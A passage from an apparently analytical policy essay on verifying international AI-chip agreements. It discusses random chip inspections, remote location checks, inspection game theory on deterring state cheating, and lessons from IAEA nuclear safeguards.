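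Trained staff and access are harder to obtain. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that the US export-control agency selected only 642 of more than 9.3 million exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The agency already uses other evidence to choose where to go. Its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk cases. According to Grunewald, a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

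The agency also failed to make full use of the checks it had planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 23 of the 642 planned checks never took place. Another 76 stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year, mostly because specialists had not rated the results and passed them on. A visit can't change anyone's estimate if nobody reads the result, so an inspectorate short of analysts may gain more from processing its reports than from making another trip.

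The IAEA operates on a much larger scale. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it carried out more than 3,000 field inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, and its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days there. Baker estimates that a chip agreement could involve a similar number of inspections or fewer, because the world had only 100 to 1,000 large data centres when he wrote in 2023, and fewer still with advanced AI chips.

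Access may be the hardest to get, since states worry that inspectors will steal secrets or sabotage equipment. An agreement also has to settle what a refused visit means. The US agency rates a check as "unverified" if the officer cannot complete it, and puts it in the same "unsatisfactory" category as evidence of an actual violation. A refusal can also be weighed like any other evidence. If a state that had diverted chips would refuse 30% of visits and an honest one 10%, a refusal would have a ratio of 3, and inspectors would need about 109 more clean checks elsewhere to offset it.

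### Checks without a visit

Some methods keep the random check but don't require inspectors to visit the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Owners could probably manage this, because data centres already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the illustrative state would already replace 4,500 chips a year, and 235 requests would add about 5% to that number.

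The short deadline is meant to expose chips that smugglers have taken to another country. It would be much less useful against a government that had moved chips to a secret site on its own territory, because the government could fetch the requested chip and deliver it on time. A timely return would be almost as likely under such diversion as under compliance, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

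Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. For one million chips, this would cost at least as much as Grunewald's visits, but for ten million it would be cheaper if the same servers could handle them. It would also cover every connected chip instead of a sample. But it cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and an owner can falsify the timing by rerouting the signal.

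Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods, with continuous location signals, occasional video inspections, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. Inspectors can also replace several visits with one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they count the chips once and install security cameras to check that none leave.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that many of the technical methods they would ideally use are not ready, and that physical inspections can often replace them. A state without trusted power meters could therefore allow more inspections instead.

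Listner and colleagues describe how an inspectorate could choose among such combinations. For each budget, a computer works out how a state would respond to each set of measures, and the inspectorate picks the cheapest set that is effective enough. This requires a cost and a detection probability for every measure. Published figures give a rough cost for visiting declared sites, but the detection probabilities for secret sites are largely guesswork, so the result would be least reliable for hidden stocks.

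Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, outside evidence would save little inspection effort at declared sites, because parties would accept continuous on-site verification of how their chips are used. As a precedent for constant oversight of private businesses, the draft cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. If inspectors were already on site every day, a few hundred more chip checks would require no extra visits, and outside evidence would be useful mainly for finding hidden stocks of chips.

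## How a state's reactions limit the exchange

The exchange rates between chip checks and other evidence assume that a cheating state ignores how inspectors weigh the evidence. A state that knows which evidence leads inspectors to do fewer checks can change how it cheats. In the two-year example, matching power readings cut the number of chip checks from 235 to 36, assuming that all 10,000 missing chips came from one site. If inspectors announced this rule, a state could take 1,000 chips from each of the ten sites instead. Matching readings would then be only weak evidence against diversion, and 36 clean checks would leave the total probability of a violation at about 3.5% instead of 1%.

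*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test that becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data. The likelihood ratio of any evidence therefore depends on which violation the state chooses.

### A game between the state and its inspectors

Listner and colleagues set out such a game for nuclear weapons programmes. The state either complies or follows one of several routes to weapons material, and the inspectors choose a set of measures. The outcome depends on whether the inspectors raise an alarm.

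| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspectors 0 | State −f, inspectors −e |
| State cheats along route i | State dᵢ, inspectors −c | State −b, inspectors −a |

The state's best outcome is to cheat undetected, and its worst is to be caught cheating. For the inspectors, an undetected violation is the worst outcome, but a detected one is also a loss because they would rather have prevented it.

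The gain dᵢ depends on how hard the route is. The grades that experts give each step add up to the route's length. Dividing the shortest route's length by the length of route i gives dᵢ, so the easiest route has a gain of 1 and one twice as long has a gain of 0.5. If βᵢ is the chance that every measure misses every step of the route, the state can expect

dᵢβᵢ − b(1 − βᵢ).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Listner and colleagues measure effectiveness as 100% plus the inspectors' expected payoff, with c set to 1. A score of 0% means the state cheats with no chance of detection, and 100% means it complies and there are almost surely no false alarms.

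The same game can represent a chip agreement. Suppose a state gains 1 from diversion and 0.8 from a hidden stock, which takes more preparation, and the penalty b is 4. The inspectors lose half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one, and there are no false alarms. The table compares two illustrative inspection plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting diversion | 95% | 70% |
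| Chance of detecting a hidden stock | 10% | 20% |
| State's expected payoff from diversion | −3.75 | −2.50 |
| State's expected payoff from a hidden stock | +0.32 | −0.16 |
| State's best choice | Hidden stock | Compliance |
| Effectiveness | 5% | 100% |

Plan A has the higher average detection probability, but it fails because the state can choose the route that inspectors watch least. Further checks of declared chips would not improve the plan.

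### How much detection deters a state

If there are no false alarms, compliance gives the state a payoff of 0. Let p be the detection probability, d the gain from cheating and b the penalty. Cheating does not pay if

d(1 − p) − bp < 0, which means p > d / (d + b).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control in general. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, if the penalty is four times the gain, and 50% if the two are equal. The condition has to hold for every route open to the state.

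A threshold of 20% is far below the 95% detection probability used for most of the earlier samples. If the illustrative state diverts 10,000 of its million chips, 23 checks are enough for a 20% chance of detection, compared with 299 for a 95% chance. The difference in the number of checks is larger for smaller diversions. The next table assumes that the gain is proportional to the number of chips taken, while the penalty stays at four times the gain from 10,000 chips.

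| Chips diverted | Detection needed to deter | Checks needed to deter | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 25 | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 23 | 299 |
| 50,000 | 56% | 16 | 59 |

Under these assumptions, 25 checks deter a diversion of any size. A smaller diversion is harder to detect, but the state also gains less from it. This would not hold if the gain came in jumps, for example if a state needed only 1,000 more chips to finish an important project.

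### Deterring a state and being sure of it

Deterrence and confidence are different aims, and enough monitoring for one may be far too little for the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. With the paper's illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other country discovers the advance in time and resumes the race. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so cheating is deterred when the chance of timely discovery is above 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%.

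At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, each country is willing to pay for at most about 1.7 times the monitoring that deterrence requires, which would leave the chance of success at about 51%.

A government that trusts the other side's reasoning might accept this, since a deterred state won't try to divert chips. But estimates of the penalty and the gain are guesses about how a foreign government values them. That government might think its chips will win a war, or expect its allies to block any penalty. Confidence based on deterrence depends on those guesses, while a clean sample of 299 chips is evidence against a large diversion whatever the state's motives.

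### Why some sampling should continue

Deterrence also affects the prior. In the earlier example, a compliant state had a 3% chance of starting to divert chips within a year, but that chance presumably depends on whether the state expects inspections. Inspectors might stop sampling because the probability of diversion had fallen to 1%. If the yearly chance of new diversion then rose to 15%, the probability of diversion would reach about 16% a year later, but inspectors who still assumed a 3% yearly chance would calculate 4%.

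Public transport has the same problem. If every passenger paid, ticket inspectors would collect no fines, but without inspectors many passengers would stop paying. Avenhaus reports that Munich's city treasurer nevertheless complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of inspectors. In Avenhaus's model, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, however few people are caught. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%.

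An agreement should fix in advance a *sampling floor*, a minimum level of random inspection that continues however reassuring the other evidence is. Otherwise, inspectors who decide afresh each year will be tempted to skip inspections of a state that seems honest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has too few inspections to cover the whole period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the state complies as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspector would do best not to inspect a state that always complied, so in equilibrium the state sometimes cheats.

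Commitment also helps when tests sometimes wrongly indicate a violation. In Avenhaus's model, inspectors who are free not to verify cannot eliminate cheating if such false alarms occur. Suppose a test detects 95% of violations and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and a false alarm harms the inspectors as much as catching a violation instead of missing it benefits them. The state then cheats 5% of the time. If the inspectors always verify and credibly announce a suitable false-alarm rate in advance, the state complies.

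A fixed number of visits is a poor way to guarantee a minimum level of inspection, because the state can count the visits and knows when none are left. In von Stengel's game with twelve months, one inspection and a penalty four times the gain from cheating, the best schedule gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 16 chance of the visit and the last month a 5 in 16 chance. The state waits for the visit and then cheats, so it has a 69% chance of getting to cheat, which is the chance that the visit comes before the last month. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public randomising device. If every month had a slightly more than 20% chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, the state would never have a month when it was safe to cheat.

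In this game, the inspector can detect a violation only in the month it happens, whereas a later chip inspection can still reveal that a chip is missing. But the floor must be high enough for inspectors to make enough checks before the state secures its gain. In the illustrative state, they would need to make 25 checks a year if that takes a year, or 25 a quarter if it takes three months. They would still visit about nine of the ten sites in each round. A state that knew its replicas would pass the checks could ignore the floor.

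The floor may have to rise over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that is behind could catch up in 12 months at the start but in 5.7 months after two years. Over those two years, the chance that the same monitoring would discover a secret advance in time falls from 32% to 17%.

### Could penalties or intelligence replace the floor?

A harsher penalty lowers the probability of detection needed for deterrence. If the penalty were 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of detection would be enough. The chance could never be zero, however, because a state that cannot be caught has no reason to fear a penalty.

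Other governments must also be willing to impose the penalty. In Gan's game, the penalty is that the other country resumes development, which brings extra costs and a higher risk of catastrophe. In the example, resuming is worthwhile because the country recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 at an extra cost of 0.8. If the extra cost were above 1.2, the country would have no reason to carry out the threat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists milder responses to ambiguous findings, such as requests for clarification, focused investigations, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. These are easier to carry out, but a request for clarification would hardly harm a violator four times as much as cheating would benefit it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would be enough to deter a violation.

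An agreement can also deter cheating by reducing what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a country's chance of winning an AI race. A larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe would also help, since a defector would lose that protection.

Intelligence is a better substitute. In the earlier example, if 300 people know about a hidden stock, the chance that one of them reports it within a year is about 56%. If a diversion involved as many people, and their reports led to proof at least half the time, the chance of detection would exceed 20% without any sampling. But a state can limit how many people know. If only 30 do, the chance of a report falls to about 8%, and the penalty would have to be almost twelve times the gain to deter the diversion, even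 if every report led to proof.

The state also knows less about the intelligence used against it than about the inspections. Inspectors can publish their sample size, so the state can work out its chance of being caught. A government usually cannot reveal how good its spies are, so the inspected state may underestimate them and cheat. It may also overestimate them and comply, but an agreement cannot rely on that. Good intelligence is therefore a reason to keep the floor on inspections low, but only a weak reason to abolish it when 25 checks cost so little.

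The floor does nothing to deter a hidden stock. Searches, foreign records and human sources have to deter that violation by themselves.

### Which evidence a state can influence

Some evidence depends on the state's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten note that other governments can use satellites without it, while aircraft need access to the state's airspace and electricity records need a utility's cooperation. A state can close its airspace, and it may own the utility. National intelligence doesn't need the state's consent, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that third parties find it harder to verify.

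A state may be able to influence even the evidence it cannot block. No government can stop a foreign satellite from passing overhead, but it can decide what to build and where. Koopmanschap and Barten rate every method of finding hidden facilities as weaker against deliberate concealment, which they consider under-researched.

A random sample is among the hardest things for a state to influence, even if it knows the sampling method, provided that inspectors draw the sample themselves after the state's last chance to move chips. Foreign suppliers' records are also hard for the state to change, but it can easily control its own customs records and how many people share a secret.

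### Worst-case likelihood ratios

Inspectors can allow for a state's reactions by using the likelihood ratio for the route that suits the state best:

worst-case ratio = the largest value, over all feasible routes, of P(evidence | route) / P(evidence | compliance).

The true ratio cannot be higher, however the state chooses among those routes. The table compares these ratios with the ones used earlier. The first two rows are for a diversion of 10,000 chips, and the others are for a hidden stock of the same size. All the ratios are illustrative.

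| Evidence | What the state can choose | Earlier ratio | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 clean checks that replicas cannot pass | Nothing that affects the draw | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Matching power readings | How many sites to take chips from | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Closed chip balance | Whether to use records it controls | 0.88 | 1 |
| Satellite search that finds nothing | How visible its sites are | 0.5 | 0.9 |
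| Year without a tip | How many people know | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The worst-case ratio for power readings assumes that the meters' errors are independent. For a hidden stock, multiplying the last three rows gives 0.70 instead of 0.20, so the probability after the first year is 3.7% instead of 1.1%.

Multiplying the worst ratio for each source can be too pessimistic, because a state may have no single route that is best against all of them. Suppose a satellite search would find an ordinary building half the time, and 30 people would know about it. If the search finds nothing and a year passes without tips, the combined ratio is 0.5 × 0.92, or 0.46. A site that the search cannot find might require 300 people, which gives 1 × 0.44, or 0.44. Multiplying the worst ratio for each source gives 1 × 0.92, or 0.92, which describes a site that the search cannot find and only 30 people know about. If no such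 site is feasible, the correct worst case is 0.46.

When inspectors set the sampling floor, they can also exclude routes that would be too hard to be worth taking. In Listner and colleagues' game, a route four times as long as the easiest one has a gain of 0.25, so a penalty of 4 deters it with a detection probability of only 6%. A government that wants to be sure of compliance and doubts its estimate of the state's motives should still include such a route.

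## What happened when nuclear inspectors relied more on information

Nuclear inspectors have already tried replacing some routine checks with other evidence. For about two decades, the IAEA inspected mainly the material and facilities that states had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. After that failure, in the early 1990s, the IAEA's governing board asked it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the agency secretariat's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). A chip declaration would be incorrect if it listed chips that had gone missing, and incomplete if it left out a hidden stock.

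The IAEA already had the right to look for undeclared material, but it had few tools for doing so. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. States that do so report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on the sensitive equipment they make and export. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

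### Judging a state as a whole

The IAEA calls its current method the state-level concept. It works in five steps.

1. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon. If the state has only a reactor, one path is to remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant.
2. They rank the paths and set objectives for each, such as detecting missing spent fuel or signs of secret reprocessing.
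3. They choose measures for each objective, and where possible more than one, so that they can compare costs.
4. They turn these measures into a plan for the year, which inspectors and staff at headquarters carry out.
5. A group of specialists assigned to the state compares the results with everything else the IAEA knows about it and follows up anything that does not fit. A committee reviews the group's findings, and the IAEA then reports a conclusion for the year.

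States supply much of the IAEA's information. The agency receives about 700,000 accounting entries from them a year, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It gets much of its other information from its own inspections, cameras, seals and samples. It also uses scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and information that other governments volunteer.

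In many of its checks, the IAEA looks for contradictions between sources. When one state reports sending material to another, the IAEA looks for the matching entry in the other state's report. It compares declared stocks of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses this metal as shielding. If a satellite image shows a building that is missing from a declared site map, the IAEA asks the state to explain. The IAEA says that considering all the information together has, in a number of cases, led it to material and activities that states should have declared.

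Inspectors still travel. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, and the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

### The broader conclusion

If a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA will conclude only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. For a state with both, it can reach what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To do so, it must have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, and resolved any inconsistencies it found.

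The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA reported that the 2024 total was also 75 and included Morocco for the first time.

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can inspect the state's declared sites less intensively and no longer has to pursue every objective on every path each year. For spent fuel from power reactors, for example, Cooley and Moran write in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that the IAEA might accept a lower detection probability or a longer interval between checks.

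The IAEA's older inspection rules set detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. They also set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, with less time allowed for material closer to being usable in a weapon: a month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

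Confidence about secret sites can justify fewer checks at declared ones because spent fuel is of little use for a bomb until someone has extracted the plutonium. A state that diverts the fuel also needs a reprocessing plant, so inspectors have a second chance to catch the state if they can find the plant. Suppose they would find a secret plant 80% of the time. If their fuel checks detected missing fuel only half the time, the chance of missing both steps would be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The overall detection probability would be 90%, the same as for a much more thorough check of the fuel alone. This assumes that states good at hiding the plant are no better than others at hiding the missing fuel.

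### How much inspection it saved

In 2014 the IAEA supported its claim of greater efficiency by comparing three groups of states. The first group had the broader conclusion and the reduced inspections that go with it.

| States in 2014 | Number | Share of all safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion, reduced inspections | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional Protocol, no broader conclusion yet | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
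| No Additional Protocol | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

For each unit of material, the IAEA spent about six times as much on the second group as on the first, and about fifteen times as much on the third. Most of this difference may be unrelated to the broader conclusion. A visit to a small research reactor costs money however little uranium is there, so countries with large nuclear industries will cost less per unit under any system. The third group also included Iran and Syria, where the IAEA had serious unanswered questions.

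The comparison covers different states at one time, so it does not measure how much inspection fell in any of them. A count of inspection days in the same states before and after the change would be much better evidence. The secretariat said in its 2013 report that field effort in states with the broader conclusion is generally lower than under the first state-level plans, but it gave no figure.

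System-wide totals show no collapse in field work since the IAEA began using state-level plans in 2001. It still carried out about 3,000 inspections and similar activities in both 2023 and 2025. In the five years before the 2014 report, it also took on 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations. The IAEA may therefore have used savings in some states to cover new sites, but these totals cannot separate the effect of better information from that of cameras, random inspections or a tight budget.

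### When inspectors lose access

The IAEA reconsiders the broader conclusion every year, so a state can lose it, as Libya did in 2019. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) explains that inspectors still could not verify the status of material that Libya had earlier declared at one location. The number of states with the broader conclusion fell from 70 to 69. The IAEA still concluded that the material Libya had declared remained in peaceful use, and it did not accuse Libya of anything.

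Ukraine kept the broader conclusion that year, although inspectors had missed a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea. The European Union says the IAEA was again unable to draw that conclusion about Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA had found no sign that Ukraine was misusing declared material. In both countries, losing access was enough for the IAEA to stop drawing the conclusion, even without evidence of cheating.

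In Iran the IAEA could not support even the narrower conclusion for some material. After attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave inspectors no access to the damaged facilities. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months and could not give assurance that nobody had diverted them. Iran's enrichment programme has been among the most closely watched in the world, so the IAEA is unlikely to have lacked this assurance because satellite operators and intelligence agencies were not interested.

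North Korea has allowed no inspections since 2009. The IAEA watches the country's main nuclear site, Yongbyon, by satellite, and in 2019 it saw vehicles moving near a reactor under construction and signs consistent with uranium enrichment. But it said that without access it could not confirm whether facilities were operating or what the activities were for.

All this fits what the IAEA secretariat said in 2013 and repeated in 2014, that accounting for nuclear material, which inspectors verify on site, remains the "primary basis" for concluding that declared material was not diverted. Other information can change how often inspectors count material and where they go, but the IAEA has not claimed that such information can replace the count.

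Accounting has the opposite weakness in Syria, which has no Additional Protocol. The IAEA considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had not answered the IAEA's questions about the site by the end of 2019. The IAEA was still able to conclude for that year that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful use, because that conclusion does not cover undeclared material.

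### The dispute of 2012–2014

In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the secretariat to explain the state-level concept. Russia and other states had objected to the concept. Critics feared that the IAEA would rely on subjective judgement, treat states unequally and act on intelligence from a state's rivals. The secretariat's 2013 report did not settle the matter, so the secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 and published a much longer reply that August.

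On judgement, the secretariat replied that it considers only six factors about each state:

- its type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and technical skills
- the quality of its national accounting system
- whether methods such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections would work there
- how well it cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience there.

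The list excludes politics, and analysts consider which paths a state could take, not whether it intends to take any. In Bayesian terms, two states with the same capabilities would have equal priors.

A fixed list limits what analysts may consider but does not set how much each item should count. Cooley and Moran, who worked at the US Y-12 National Security Complex, looked for numerical measures of the factors. They concluded that the general characteristics could not be meaningfully quantified, although some of their elements could have performance indicators. Two analysts could still disagree, then, about what a government's slow reply means.

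The problem is greatest for undeclared material. The IAEA expresses its aims at declared sites as detection probabilities, but it said in its 2014 report that plans for finding undeclared material would describe the level of activity "in more general terms". The critics' objection was reasonable here, because the broader conclusion depends on this part of the assessment.

The secretariat answered the complaint about unequal treatment by promising the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It also said it did not aim to shift inspections from one group of states to another. The outcomes are still unequal, because a state without an Additional Protocol cannot earn the broader conclusion. This seems defensible, because states that accept the protocol give inspectors more evidence about undeclared activities, and that evidence is the reason for inspecting their declared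 sites less.

On intelligence, the secretariat said that third parties supply a very small part of the information it receives. It checks the credibility of each item and always begins any follow-up by approaching the state concerned. Some of the information had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility.

The small share is not very reassuring, because one item can matter more than thousands of routine entries. An accounting entry that matches another state's report hardly changes the probability of a secret plant, while a credible tip naming a building may change it a great deal. Such tips led the IAEA to most of the undeclared facilities that Baker looked at. Critics were right that rivals' intelligence matters, but without it the IAEA would probably have missed some of these facilities. Approaching the state first lets it answer a false accusation, but may also give a guilty state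 time to remove evidence.

The IAEA extended the method despite the dispute. It had state-level plans for 53 states in 2014 and 131 in 2019. Those 131 states held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements.

### What would carry over to chips

Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material because they carry serial numbers. When the IAEA matches one state's records with another's, it has to compare measured quantities, and a small loss can be indistinguishable from measurement error.

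Chip inspectors could also copy what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. A nuclear plant's operator regularly submits data on its activities to an electronic mailbox, which timestamps each entry and does not let the operator take it back. Inspectors can later check a random selection. A data centre could submit the serial numbers of the chips in each rack every day, before it knew which ones inspectors would pick. If a chip were missing from its rack, the operator could no longer change the list to say it had gone for repair the week before.

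Environmental sampling would not work for chip inspections. Work with nuclear material leaves particles on surfaces, which inspectors can wipe up and analysts can compare with the processes the state has declared. Chips give off no radiation, and inspectors could not tell from a swab of a warehouse floor that chips had been stored there and removed.

The argument for checking spent fuel less often is also much weaker for chips. A diverted chip needs only a building with power and cooling, not a secret processing plant. In the worst case considered earlier, a satellite search would find a well-hidden site with 10,000 chips only 10% of the time. If a check of declared chips detected half of all diversions, adding this search would raise the detection rate to 55%, compared with 90% in the spent-fuel example. By the IAEA's logic, chips belong with separated plutonium, in the category that inspectors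 check most often. Even a month between checks could be too long, because 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

The next table applies the IAEA's three detection levels to the illustrative state, where 10,000 of a million chips may be missing and the prior probability of diversion is 5%.

| Detection probability | Clean checks needed | Probability of diversion afterwards |
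|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 69 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 23 | 4.0% |

At the lowest level, inspectors would learn very little from a clean sample. Those 23 checks might still deter the state if it expected a penalty four times its gain, but they would give other governments little confidence.

Chip inspectors would also start without the IAEA's long experience. At first, they would not know how often innocent mismatches occur. The model for comprehensive safeguards agreements dates from 1971, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in 1999. Panama's Additional Protocol entered into force in December 2001, and 18 years later the IAEA had not finished the evaluation needed to draw the broader conclusion for Panama.

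The IAEA has not tried this system on the United States or China, the states that matter most for AI chips. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, both have voluntary agreements under which each offers a list of facilities and the IAEA selects some to inspect. The IAEA's conclusions about them cover only the nuclear material in the selected facilities, and it does not draw the broader conclusion for either country.
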